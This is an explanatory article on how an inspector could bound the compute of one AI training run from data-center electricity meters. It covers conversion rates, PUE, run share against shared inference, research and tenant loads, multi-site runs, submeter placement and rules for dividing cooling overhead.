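# Separating one training run's energy from shared data-center loads

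## How can an electricity meter limit the size of a training run?

A training run is the computing job that produces an AI model. The model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. A computer feeds training data through the model, scores its predictions, adjusts the parameters to improve the score, and repeats this for weeks or months. Using the finished model to answer queries is called inference. For the largest models, a training run occupies thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which together use a great deal of electricity. The data center's electricity meter therefore gives some indication of the run's size, and an outsider can read it without seeing the developer's code. However, the meter usually also records electricity used for other work.

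The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Floating-point numbers are the format in which computers store fractions and very large values, and one FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two of them. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines the term a little more widely, to include any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explains a rule of thumb for estimating the total for language models. Passing one token (a word or part of a word) forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, the rule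 gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Why check computation against electricity

Several laws and proposals impose duties based on the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 for a time required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill now before Congress, would let a federal body limit the inputs to frontier model development, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and computation is an obvious candidate. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly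 10²⁷ FLOP when he criticized a proposed 10²⁵ cutoff (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

The figure comes from the developer, who may have a reason to report a low one. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare several estimates based on different evidence, including one that infers hardware hours from the energy used in training. The AI Act already requires developers to document both the computation and the known or estimated energy consumption, so the data for a comparison should exist. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, and they note that honest estimates by different methods can differ by a factor of two. An electricity estimate accurate to within a factor of two or three would therefore be a useful cross-check, but one uncertain by a factor of ten would catch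 only the most blatant under-reporting.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a treaty that caps the computation used in any training run, and assumes that any cheating would come from a well-resourced government. Software counters on the chips would give a treaty inspector only weak evidence, because the operator controls the chips. A meter on the power feed is physically separate from the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calls power metering a promising part of verification because the readings reach the inspector without passing through any silicon or software the operator controls.

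### From joules to operations

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance in the circuit. That takes energy, which ends up as heat. Kimpson and colleagues write the power draw at any moment as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that one operation costs, and P₀ is the overhead: leakage current, idle draw, cooling and the movement of data in and out. Adding up the power over the whole period gives the total energy, which has to cover every operation plus the overhead. Running the chip more slowly does not avoid the cost, since the same operations still require the same switching (a lower voltage does make each one cheaper).

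To check a training run it is easier to fold the overhead into an average and turn the relation around:

FLOP = IT energy × conversion rate

IT energy is the electricity, in joules, that reaches the computing equipment, excluding cooling and distribution losses. The conversion rate is the number of FLOP performed per joule of IT energy, averaged over everything the equipment does, including moving data and waiting. Multiplying IT energy by the highest plausible rate gives an upper compute bound, the most computation that the electricity allows, and multiplying it by the lowest plausible rate gives a lower bound. The rate depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which an electricity meter records.

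The energy used for a given amount of computation can also vary a lot for mundane reasons. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained the same image classifier twice on one server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Both runs made 200 passes over the same pictures, so the algorithm required the same arithmetic each time. Only the batch size, the number of pictures processed at once, changed. The run with small batches took more than 26 hours and used 123 kWh, while the run with large batches took about five hours and used 30 kWh. Average GPU utilization was 36% in the slow run and 77% in the fast one, and the server kept drawing several kilowatts while its chips were underused. Someone who had only the energy totals and applied one conversion rate to both would have concluded that the slow run was about four times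 as large.

The hardware can also execute more operations than the training algorithm requires. Kimpson and colleagues call the executed operations hardware operations and the required ones model FLOPs. Every executed operation uses energy whether or not the algorithm needed it, so a meter reading reflects the hardware operations, not the model FLOPs. For example, training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing all of them would raise the hardware operations from about six to about eight per parameter per token, a third more, without changing the finished model.

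Legal definitions of training computation also differ from what a meter measures. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models let them leave out recomputation, model evaluations, and exploratory research that improves the model only through what the staff learn from it, although all of this work uses electricity. The Commission does count computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer later discarded, and some of this may have happened in another building months earlier. A developer can therefore report honestly and still give a figure that doesn't match an accurate meter reading. The Commission requires only that the developer's estimate be accurate to within 30%.

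### What the meter adds together

The facility meter records all electricity that enters the data center. What it records breaks down as follows:

Facility energy = PUE × (run + other tenants + inference + research jobs + storage and network + idle machines)

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity use of its IT equipment, measured at the plug. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour used by IT equipment comes with another 0.2 kWh for cooling, pumps and losses in power distribution. The division between IT load and infrastructure is partly a convention. Fans inside a server count as IT load because they draw power through the server's plug, while a chiller outside it counts as infrastructure.

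The terms in the brackets add up to the IT energy. The run is the energy used by the machines assigned to the training job. Other tenants are customers who rent space or machines in the same building, and their work may have nothing to do with AI. Inference is the energy used to answer queries with finished models, which may belong to the same developer. Research jobs are the smaller training runs and tests that a developer uses to decide how to build the next model. Storage and network equipment, which holds the data and connects the machines, serves several jobs at once. Idle machines are switched on but have no work, and they still draw considerable power. Latif and colleagues measured 1.86 kW for their eight-GPU server at idle, nearly a quarter of what it drew while training a language model.

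Everything in the brackets except the run is other load. The run share is the fraction of the IT energy that the run used, a number between zero and one, and with it the basic relation applies to a single job:

FLOP of the run = run share × IT energy × conversion rate

Meters can measure the IT energy, and knowing the hardware can at least narrow the range of possible conversion rates. The facility total contains no information about the training run's share. Metering each tenant separately would remove the other tenants' energy from the total, but the remaining loads would still be mixed together.

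### A facility averaging 50 MW

Suppose a facility meter shows an average draw of 50 MW over 90 days, the PUE is 1.2, and each joule of IT energy yields an illustrative 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. One run could fit this window, since Erben and colleagues give two to four months as the usual length of a modern training run.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility energy | 50 MW × 2,160 hours | 108 GWh |
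| IT energy | 108 GWh ÷ 1.2 | 90 GWh, or 3.24 × 10¹⁴ J |
| Computation allowed | 3.24 × 10¹⁴ J × 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule | about 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The illustrative rate of 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule comes from the H100 server. The Commission's guidelines put the peak speed of one H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second, so eight have a combined peak of about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Latif and colleagues measured a median of 7.92 kW for such a server while it trained a language model with 13 billion parameters. Dividing the peak speed by the power gives almost exactly 10¹² FLOP per joule. No real run sustains peak speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. Erben and colleagues report that language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed, and the illustrative rate assumes 30%.

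This percentage, called model FLOP utilization, counts only the operations that the algorithm requires. The 9.7 × 10²⁵ figure therefore includes only required operations, and the hardware may have executed more. Model FLOP utilization also differs from the GPU load that monitoring software displays, which averaged 93% in the 13-billion-parameter run. A chip can be busy nearly all the time and still work far below its peak speed.

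Another utilization value would have been just as defensible. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, and the full range from 20% to 60% would put the result anywhere from 6.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the power draw stayed the same. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of the standard 16 also roughly doubles the peak speed. Newkirk and colleagues found that even demanding training drew on average only about three quarters of the server's manufacturer-rated 10.2 kW. An inspector who divided by the rated power would get about 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule and a ceiling of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too low and could lead the inspector to miss hidden computation. Holding the rate at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule means that any change in the answer comes from the sharing of the meter.

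With the rate fixed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size that Sacks attributed to the leading models, would need more than ten times the electricity that the meter recorded for this facility. The facility therefore could not have trained such a model by itself in 90 days.

The facility's total energy use sets an upper limit on the size of any single training run, but the lower limit is zero. If one run had used the whole facility, it could have reached 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two and a half times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B and just short of the threshold in the former US executive order. But a run that only just reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have needed 9.3 GWh of the 90 GWh, a run share of about 10%. The rest could have gone to chatbot queries or to customers running workloads unrelated to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists climate simulation,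 molecular dynamics and financial modeling among the workloads that power monitoring cannot distinguish from AI training without other signals. The facility could also have used the same 108 GWh without hosting any training run.

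## What else draws power behind the same meter?

A training run's share of the metered energy depends largely on who occupies the building. A data center leased to many customers, one run by a cloud company and one housing an AI developer's own cluster could each draw an average of 50 MW for 90 days, but the power would go to different work in each.

### Who shares the building

In a colocation building, a landlord supplies space, power and cooling to many customers, who install their own equipment or rent machines. One customer may be training a model while its neighbors host websites and payroll systems. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) put the typical colocation building at 500 kW to 20 MW, so a 50 MW building would be large. They note that colocation operators often know little about how much power individual racks or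 servers use. Such a landlord couldn't calculate the training run's share of the metered energy, even if it wanted to help an inspector.

A hyperscale region is a group of large data centers where one company runs its own services and rents capacity to others. A single site can exceed 100 MW. Google's and Meta's AI labs, for example, use only part of what their parent companies own. The owner could in principle account for every machine, but Vercellino and colleagues report that hyperscale companies rarely disclose their facilities' loads, which they consider commercially sensitive.

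Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, suggest how much uncertainty this sharing creates. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity, measured in H100 GPUs, that five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The 90% range is about 1.0 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind and 0.6 million to 1.6 million for Meta's lab. Epoch AI attributes these wide ranges to uncertainty about how the two parent companies divide their chips among the AI lab, cloud customers and other AI applications. The range for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, is much narrower, from 551,000 to 700,000.

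Cloud companies also host their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so one Google region could hold training runs by both Google DeepMind and a rival lab. Many AI data centers do no work for the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half.

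When one developer has a cluster to itself, the meter reading doesn't include power used for other companies' work. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes such a cluster in Japan, with 100 servers, each with eight H100 GPUs. One research project had exclusive use of it while adapting two existing language models, of about 70 billion parameters each, to medical work.

A single-tenant site is the same arrangement on the scale of a whole data center. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built, and part of the newer Colossus 2, according to clawdbytes (2026). Colossus 1 has the computing capacity of about 300,000 H100s. Its facility meter would record only the power used for Anthropic's work, while a meter at Colossus 2 would combine the power used by at least two companies. Anthropic may later have its own sites too, since its filing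 to go public includes plans to set up data centers (Forlini, 2026).

The tenant can also change while the meter stays the same. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either side can end Anthropic's contracts for SpaceX capacity on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first contract and March 2027 for the second. An inspector would therefore need to know who occupied a site during the period the readings cover.

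### How one developer divides its machines

Even a meter that covers a single developer covers much more than one run. On the SAKURAONE cluster, 76.9% of jobs used only one server, but they took just 1.8% of the GPU time (the number of GPUs a job held multiplied by the hours it held them). Jobs on 17 or more servers were 3.3% of the total but took 73.3% of the GPU time. Most of these large jobs continued training the two base models on various datasets, so the 73.3% covers several training runs, each with a smaller share.

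The mix of jobs changed during the project. Konishi and colleagues saw a steady stream of large jobs from mid-January to early March 2025. From mid-February, medium-sized jobs became more common as the team moved to fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower task. A training run's share of the energy calculated for January would have been wrong for March, even though the building, hardware and tenant were the same.

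GPU time is also only a rough guide to energy. Jobs on 17 to 32 servers had a median GPU utilization of 98.4%, compared with 23.4% for jobs on one server and 17.7% for jobs on two. Many of the small jobs prepared data or tested models, and their GPUs were idle most of the time. Since an idle GPU draws less power, the large jobs probably used a larger share of the electricity than of the GPU time.

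Unlike this project, the leading developers have to answer the public's queries, and this inference takes up a large part of their capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, with a larger share for R&D the year before. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used press reports that put 2025 spending on R&D compute at $4.1 billion. A reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue implies about $2.7 billion for inference, so R&D took about 60% of the total. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 alone was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

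Only a small part of R&D compute spending goes to final training runs, the runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. Two smaller Chinese developers were measured over periods ending in 2025. MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million on final runs, and Z.ai spent 12.3% of its $216 million. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

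The two Chinese companies disclosed their R&D spending when they went public, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They calculated the GPU-hours needed from each model's FLOP, assuming roughly 15% to 35% of peak speed for most kinds of training, and priced each GPU-hour at $1.50 to $3.00. The estimates are quite uncertain. MiniMax's Hailuo 02 model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and leaving out the Hailuo family reduces the company's figure from 22.6% to 12.2%.

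These percentages are shares of spending, and the shares of electricity would be somewhat different. A company pays the same rent for an idle GPU as for a working one, and Denain and Wu point out that research involves more waiting, debugging and failed jobs than a final run. If GPUs used for research drew half as much power on average as GPUs in final runs, final runs with 10% of the spending would use about 18% of the electricity.

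If final runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, they took about 5% of all its compute. A run share of 5% at the 50 MW facility would mean 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the EU's threshold. But an inspector could not assume that a company-wide average applies to a single site, because the developer could place a final run in one building and its chatbot in another. The run share could then be close to 100% at the first site and zero at the second.

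Developers can break down their own use in much more detail. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they allocate compute, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measures. Anthropic estimated that in the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute and R&D driven by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A company that can sort a week's compute by purpose could presumably also report the share used by its largest training run, though these categories don't isolate one.

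### Which equipment uses the power

All of this work uses power in other hardware besides the GPUs. A GPU server also contains host processors (CPUs), which prepare data and start tasks on the GPUs, as well as memory, fans and network cards. Outside the servers, network switches and storage systems draw power too. The storage systems hold checkpoints, which are copies of the model that a run saves in case it has to restart.

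*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that GPUs account for about 60% of the power in multi-GPU servers and roughly 41% of the total in AI clusters. If both figures held for the same cluster, the GPU servers would draw about two-thirds of its power, and the network, storage and everything else would draw the rest. This split is only approximate because the two estimates come from different studies.

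In measurements on newer hardware, GPUs account for a larger share of server power. Vercellino and colleagues tested servers with four H100 GPUs and two CPUs. Each GPU drew 72.5 W at idle and 696 W in a stress test, while each CPU drew 64 W and 339 W. The GPUs therefore drew 69% of the processors' combined power at idle and 80% in the stress test. Including memory, fans and network cards would reduce both percentages. Latif and colleagues' server had eight GPUs rated at a maximum of 700 W each, or 5.6 kW in total. The server drew 7.92 kW while training a language model, so at their rated maximum the GPUs would have accounted for 71% of its power, leaving at least 2.3 kW for everything else. An inspector with power readings only from the GPUs would need to add a substantial amount for other equipment, and that amount would vary with the workload.

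The power of shared network and storage equipment is harder to assign to one job. On SAKURAONE, 24 switches connect the GPU servers, and four storage servers hold the files for every job. The designers expected two or three large training jobs to run side by side, each saving checkpoints of several terabytes every hour. When Konishi and colleagues examined the network traffic of one 32-server job, a smaller job was using the same switches, and the switches' counters could not separate the two. The switches' electricity is also hard to separate. An inspector could divide it by GPU time or by traffic, but neither rule is obviously correct. The choice of rule has a limited effect, because no rule can assign the run more than the shared equipment's total consumption.

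### How mixing changes the power curve

Power readings taken over time contain more information than a 90-day total, and they could help separate training from inference if the two draw different amounts of power. Vercellino and colleagues provide some evidence on whether they do. They recorded power ten times a second while H100 servers fine-tuned a language model, trained an image generator and answered queries. They then used the recordings to simulate a year of minute-by-minute power use at two data centers, excluding cooling. One was a 10 MW colocation site with about 2,840 servers running training and fine-tuning jobs, which arrived in a pattern based on records from Shanghai AI Lab. The other was a 1 MW inference site with 284 servers, whose queries followed usage patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

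| Average share of servers in use | 10 MW colocation site: mean power | 10 MW colocation site: highest power | 1 MW inference site: mean power | 1 MW inference site: highest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.38 MW | 6.08 MW | 0.26 MW | 0.46 MW |
| 40% | 3.56 MW | 7.34 MW | 0.39 MW | 0.80 MW |
| 60% | 4.74 MW | 7.31 MW | 0.53 MW | 0.80 MW |
| 80% | 5.91 MW | 7.32 MW | 0.66 MW | 0.80 MW |

With every server in use, the colocation site drew about 73% of its rated power and the inference site about 80%. That is roughly 2.6 kW per server for training and 2.8 kW for inference. The difference is too small to tell training from inference by power level alone, because a slightly different choice of models could erase or reverse it.

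The number of servers in use had a much larger effect. Vercellino and colleagues set the power of an unoccupied server at 420 W, so the colocation site would draw about 1.2 MW with no jobs. Unoccupied servers accounted for about 40% of the average load at 20% utilization, but about 4% at 80% utilization, when the site received more than 10,000 jobs a day.

The daily pattern was more distinctive. Power at the inference site rose after 9 in the morning, fell after 10 at night and was lower on weekends. At 80% utilization, most of this pattern disappeared because the servers were so often full. The colocation site also had a daily pattern, because people submitted more jobs during the day. But the measured jobs used at most 64 GPUs and finished within hours, whereas a large training run would add a block of load that lasted for months.

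Vercellino and colleagues kept training and inference at separate sites. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, simulated the two sharing the same GPUs. They used the power profiles of 98,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster to represent training, and 44 million requests to language models on Azure to represent inference. They estimated the power needed to answer the requests from separate measurements on H100s. The MIT jobs had run on older V100 chips, so they multiplied those jobs' power by a constant to make the two sets comparable.

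In this simulation, inference gets GPUs first because users are waiting. Batch jobs, including training, can wait in a queue and use whatever GPUs remain. Majumder and colleagues held the number of GPUs and the overall utilization fixed and varied only inference's share of the total work. They measured how much the site's power varied around its average (standard deviation divided by the mean) and how fast it changed (median change over 15 minutes).

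As the share of inference rose, variation in total power draw first fell and then increased again, so a site that mixed inference with batch jobs was often steadier than a site with only one kind of work. Batch jobs can wait, so queued jobs start on free GPUs when queries drop off and pause when queries pick up again. This smoothing was stronger at busy sites, where spare GPUs were scarce, and weaker when batch jobs ran for longer between checkpoints, because they could then pause less often.

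The 15-minute changes, by contrast, grew at busy sites as inference was added and shrank only when inference made up most of the work. Inference queries arrive in bursts that change the GPUs' power almost immediately, while a queue absorbs bursts of batch jobs before they affect the power. Batch work offset only some of the fast changes caused by inference, so a mixed site can look steady over a day and still have sharp rises and falls within an hour.

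A smooth power curve is therefore weak evidence of one long, steady job, since a mix of chatbot queries and small jobs can also produce one. An inspector can't infer the mix from the amount of variation either, because variation falls and then rises as inference is added, so a site with a little inference and a site with a lot can have equally steady power. Fast changes in power are ambiguous in the same way, and utilization and checkpoint settings affect both measures.

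Mixing the loads changes their timing, but their energy still adds up, so the equation for the facility meter holds. When batch jobs run mainly in the gaps left by inference, the two loads tend to move in opposite directions, and a method that treats them as independent could divide the total incorrectly. It is uncertain how far this applies to a large training run. A developer would normally reserve machines for such a run and not let queries displace it, so it would appear as a constant load beneath the fluctuating ones. Both simulations also use steps of about a minute, too coarse to show the rapid power swings that large training jobs produce.

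### One run behind several meters

A run can also use more than one site, and each meter then records only part of its energy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that limits on the power available at a single location may push companies in this direction. The computation for the whole run is then a sum over all the sites:

FLOP of the run = sum over sites of (run share × IT energy × conversion rate)

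Each site needs its own figure for the run's share of the load, and usually its own PUE and conversion rate, because the buildings and chips may differ. The readings also have to cover the same run from start to finish, and its dates may not match each utility's billing period.

Suppose a run uses 40% of the IT energy at one 50 MW facility and 25% at an identical second one. The run totals 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but an inspector who knew only about the second facility would count 2.4 × 10²⁵. The electricity used at one facility limits how much of the run took place there, but it sets an upper bound on the whole run's compute only if the inspector knows that no other site took part.

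One such facility could not train a 10²⁷ FLOP model in 90 days, but eleven together could. The largest developers have more than enough capacity for that. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, 38 times 50 MW, although it also needed that capacity for inference and research.

Splitting a run across sites could also keep each one below a legal threshold. If a developer used 10% of the IT energy at each of eleven such facilities, each site would perform about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The total would be 1.07 × 10²⁶, more than ten times the threshold. An inspector who checked the sites one at a time would find none above the threshold, but the developer would still have to notify the Commission because the EU's rule applies to the model's total training computation.

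Different parts of the same training run may draw power in different patterns. Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces large numbers of answers and the developer's software adjusts the model according to how good they are. Denain and Wu describe this stage as heavy on inference and assume that it uses the chips less efficiently than earlier training. If one building produces the answers and another adjusts the model, the first building's load could easily be mistaken for a chatbot service's. An inspector adding up the run's energy would have to include that building, but would have little reason to do so from the power readings alone.

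## What does a separate meter for each tenant settle?

A landlord can measure each customer's electricity separately by installing tenant submeters behind the facility meter, on the circuits that feed each customer's equipment. A submeter's reading leaves out the neighbors' machines, so an inspector doesn't have to guess what those machines were doing. The submeter's location in the building determines what else the reading leaves out.

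### Where the submeter sits

Electricity enters a large data center through a substation, which lowers the grid's high voltage. It then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), battery systems that keep the equipment running during an outage. Power distribution units (PDUs), cabinets with circuit breakers and often a transformer, divide the supply into branch circuits, each of which feeds one or a few racks of servers. An operator can meter a tenant at any of these points.

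| Position of the meter | Tenant it suits | What the reading includes |
|---|---|---|
| Branch circuit | A few racks in a shared room | The tenant's racks and very small cable losses |
| PDU | A row of racks or a locked cage | The racks, cable losses and sometimes the PDU's own losses |
| Dedicated hall | A tenant with a room to itself | The racks, distribution losses and often the hall's fans and lighting |
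| Substation | A tenant with a whole building | Everything, including the chillers and the UPS losses |

The meter's position determines which correction the inspector has to apply. A branch-circuit reading is close to IT energy. A substation reading covers the whole facility, so the inspector has to divide it by the PUE. A hall reading falls in between. If it included overhead equal to 5% of IT energy and the inspector divided it by a building-wide PUE of 1.2, the IT energy estimate would be 12.5% too low.

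EN 50600-4-2, the European standard that German law uses to define PUE, lets operators measure IT energy at the UPS output, the PDU output or the equipment input. Losses between the UPS and the servers count as IT energy if operators measure at the UPS output, but not if they measure at the equipment input. Two operators with identical loads can therefore both follow the standard and report slightly different figures.

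It is awkward to meter a large AI tenant circuit by circuit. At the 7.92 kW that Latif and colleagues measured for an eight-GPU server in training, a tenant drawing 20 MW would have about 2,500 servers on hundreds of branch circuits, and an inspector would need a complete list of those circuits. Many servers also take power from two independent feeds in case one fails, so a meter on only one feed could miss half the load. For a tenant of this size, a few meters on a dedicated hall are easier to check, although they also measure some overhead.

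If every tenant has a submeter, the inspector can also check whether the meters cover every circuit. Subtracting all the tenants' readings from the facility total should leave only cooling, losses and the landlord's own equipment. If the remainder is too large for the cooling plant, some circuits probably have no meter.

### What stays mixed behind it

A separate meter excludes other companies' loads, which lowers the upper bound on the compute used by any of the tenant's training runs in that building. The lower bound stays at zero, because the tenant's own inference, research jobs and idle machines draw on the same circuits as its training run. Final training runs use only a small part of a leading developer's computing, so most of the metered energy could still go to other work.

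The tenant may also not be the developer. Cloud companies lease halls and whole buildings from colocation landlords and rent the machines inside to their customers. The landlord's submeter would record the cloud company as one tenant, even if three AI developers were using its servers. The cloud company could install a meter for each customer, but only where each customer has its own racks. When several customers run programs on the same server, no circuit supplies just one of them, and the operator has to estimate each customer's share from software records.

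At a single-tenant site such as Colossus 1, a submeter would mainly remove cooling and losses.

### Dividing the cooling and losses

Some figures an inspector could obtain, such as a landlord's bill, may include the tenant's share of the overhead. The landlord has to choose a rule for dividing the overhead among tenants, and that choice changes the tenant's total.

Suppose two tenants share a building for 90 days. Submeters at the racks measured 8 GWh for tenant A's equipment and 2 GWh for tenant B's. The facility meter recorded 12 GWh, so cooling and losses took 2 GWh and the PUE was 1.2. A has reserved 6 MW of capacity and B has reserved 4 MW, but B moved in recently and has installed few of its machines.

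Suppose also that 0.8 GWh of the overhead is fixed. Pumps, lighting and transformer standby losses would account for that much even if only one of the tenants were in the building. The other 1.2 GWh is proportional to the IT energy, at 0.12 GWh per GWh.

The proportional rule divides the overhead according to each tenant's share of the IT energy. A used 80% of the IT energy, so the rule assigns it 1.6 GWh of the 2 GWh overhead and assigns B the other 0.4 GWh. An equal split assigns 1 GWh to each. A split by reserved capacity assigns 60% (1.2 GWh) to A and 40% (0.8 GWh) to B.

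Another approach is to charge each tenant for the overhead that its presence adds, which economists call its marginal contribution. The trouble is that this amount depends on who was there first. If A arrives in an empty building, it adds the fixed 0.8 GWh plus 0.96 GWh for its own equipment, or 1.76 GWh, and B then adds only 0.24 GWh. If B arrives first, it adds 1.04 GWh and A adds 0.96 GWh. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average over all possible orders of arrival:

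Tenant's part = average over all orders of [v(S with the tenant) − v(S)]

S is the group of tenants who arrived earlier, and v(S) is the overhead the building would have with only those tenants. For A, the average of 1.76 and 0.96 is 1.36 GWh, and for B, the average of 1.04 and 0.24 is 0.64 GWh.

| Rule | A's overhead | B's overhead | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to IT energy | 1.60 GWh | 0.40 GWh | 9.60 GWh | 2.40 GWh |
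| Equal split | 1.00 GWh | 1.00 GWh | 9.00 GWh | 3.00 GWh |
| Reserved capacity | 1.20 GWh | 0.80 GWh | 9.20 GWh | 2.80 GWh |
| Shapley value | 1.36 GWh | 0.64 GWh | 9.36 GWh | 2.64 GWh |

B's overhead is two and a half times as high under the equal split as under the proportional rule, and its total is 25% higher. The larger tenant's total varies by less than 7%.

In this case the Shapley value splits the fixed overhead equally and the variable overhead in proportion to IT energy, so it differs from the proportional rule only in how it treats the fixed part. The two rules also agree on resistive losses in shared cables if the loads are steady. Although these losses grow with the square of the current, averaging over the orders in which tenants could arrive divides them in exact proportion to each tenant's load.

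### Why no measurement can choose the rule

The landlord could try to settle the question by switching off one tenant's machines at a time for a comparable period. The overhead would fall by 0.24 GWh with only B's machines off and by 0.96 GWh with only A's off, a total of 1.2 GWh. The remaining 0.8 GWh disappears only when both tenants leave, so the landlord can't assign it to either of them by experiment.

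Choosing among the rules is still a judgment about fairness, and there is an argument for each. The landlord sized the chillers for the capacity that the tenants reserved, which is a reason to charge B for space it isn't using. The proportional rule uses only the meter readings, so an outsider can audit it. An equal split of the fixed part is defensible because either tenant alone would have needed all of it. But splitting the whole overhead equally charges B as much as a tenant using four times the energy.

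Shapley proved that his value is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, tenants with the same effect on the overhead get equal shares, a tenant that doesn't add to the overhead gets no share, and dividing cooling and losses separately gives the same result as dividing them together. However, calculating the Shapley value requires the overhead for combinations of tenants that never occurred. With 20 tenants there are more than a million combinations, so an operator would have to rely on a model of the cooling plant, and an inspector would have to trust the model.

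The fixed part of the overhead also makes one tenant's apparent efficiency depend on its neighbor. Alone in the building, A would have a PUE of 1.22 and B would have one of 1.52, with the same equipment and cooling plant. German lawmakers have encountered this effect. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), a federal government bill to amend the Energy Efficiency Act, would give new data centers four years instead of two to reach a PUE of 1.2, on the grounds that colocation operators have little control over how heavily their customers use the equipment, especially in the first years. According to Orrick's *German Energy Efficiency Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, an earlier draft would have accepted a building designed to meet the PUE limit at 80% IT load or more, even if the real load was lower.

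A check on a tenant's computation can use only the tenant's IT energy and leave out shared loads, since chillers and transformers perform no training operations. A submeter near the racks measures that energy as 8 GWh for A and 2 GWh for B, whatever rule the landlord uses for billing.

An inspector who has only a total with overhead included should ask how the landlord allocated the overhead and reverse that calculation. Suppose the landlord split the overhead equally and B's statement shows 3 GWh. Dividing by the building's PUE of 1.2 gives 2.5 GWh of IT energy, 25% more than the correct 2 GWh. At the illustrative 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, B's upper bound would be 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP when it should be about 2.2 × 10²⁴. The same mistake gives 7.5 GWh for A, which is 6% too little.

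These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the conversion rate, but they grow with the overhead. At a PUE of 1.5, the equal split would overstate B's IT energy by 50%. In Germany, about a third of the data centers that reported individually have a PUE above 1.5, according to *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026), an article critical of the government's data center policy.

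### Germany's duty to inform customers

Since January 2024, Section 15 of Germany's Energy Efficiency Act has required data-center operators to show each of their customers the yearly energy consumption "directly attributable" to that customer. The quoted wording comes from the European Data Centre Association's unofficial *Translation of the German Energy Efficiency Act* (EUDCA, 2023).

The section doesn't specify whether part of the cooling counts as directly attributable, so an operator could plausibly report the submeter reading alone or add overhead by any of the four rules. The operator must give the figure to the customer, but not to the government or the public, so an inspector would have to get it from the operator or the customer. The Act sets fines of up to €50,000 for failures to report to the government, but its list of fines doesn't include breaches of Section 15.

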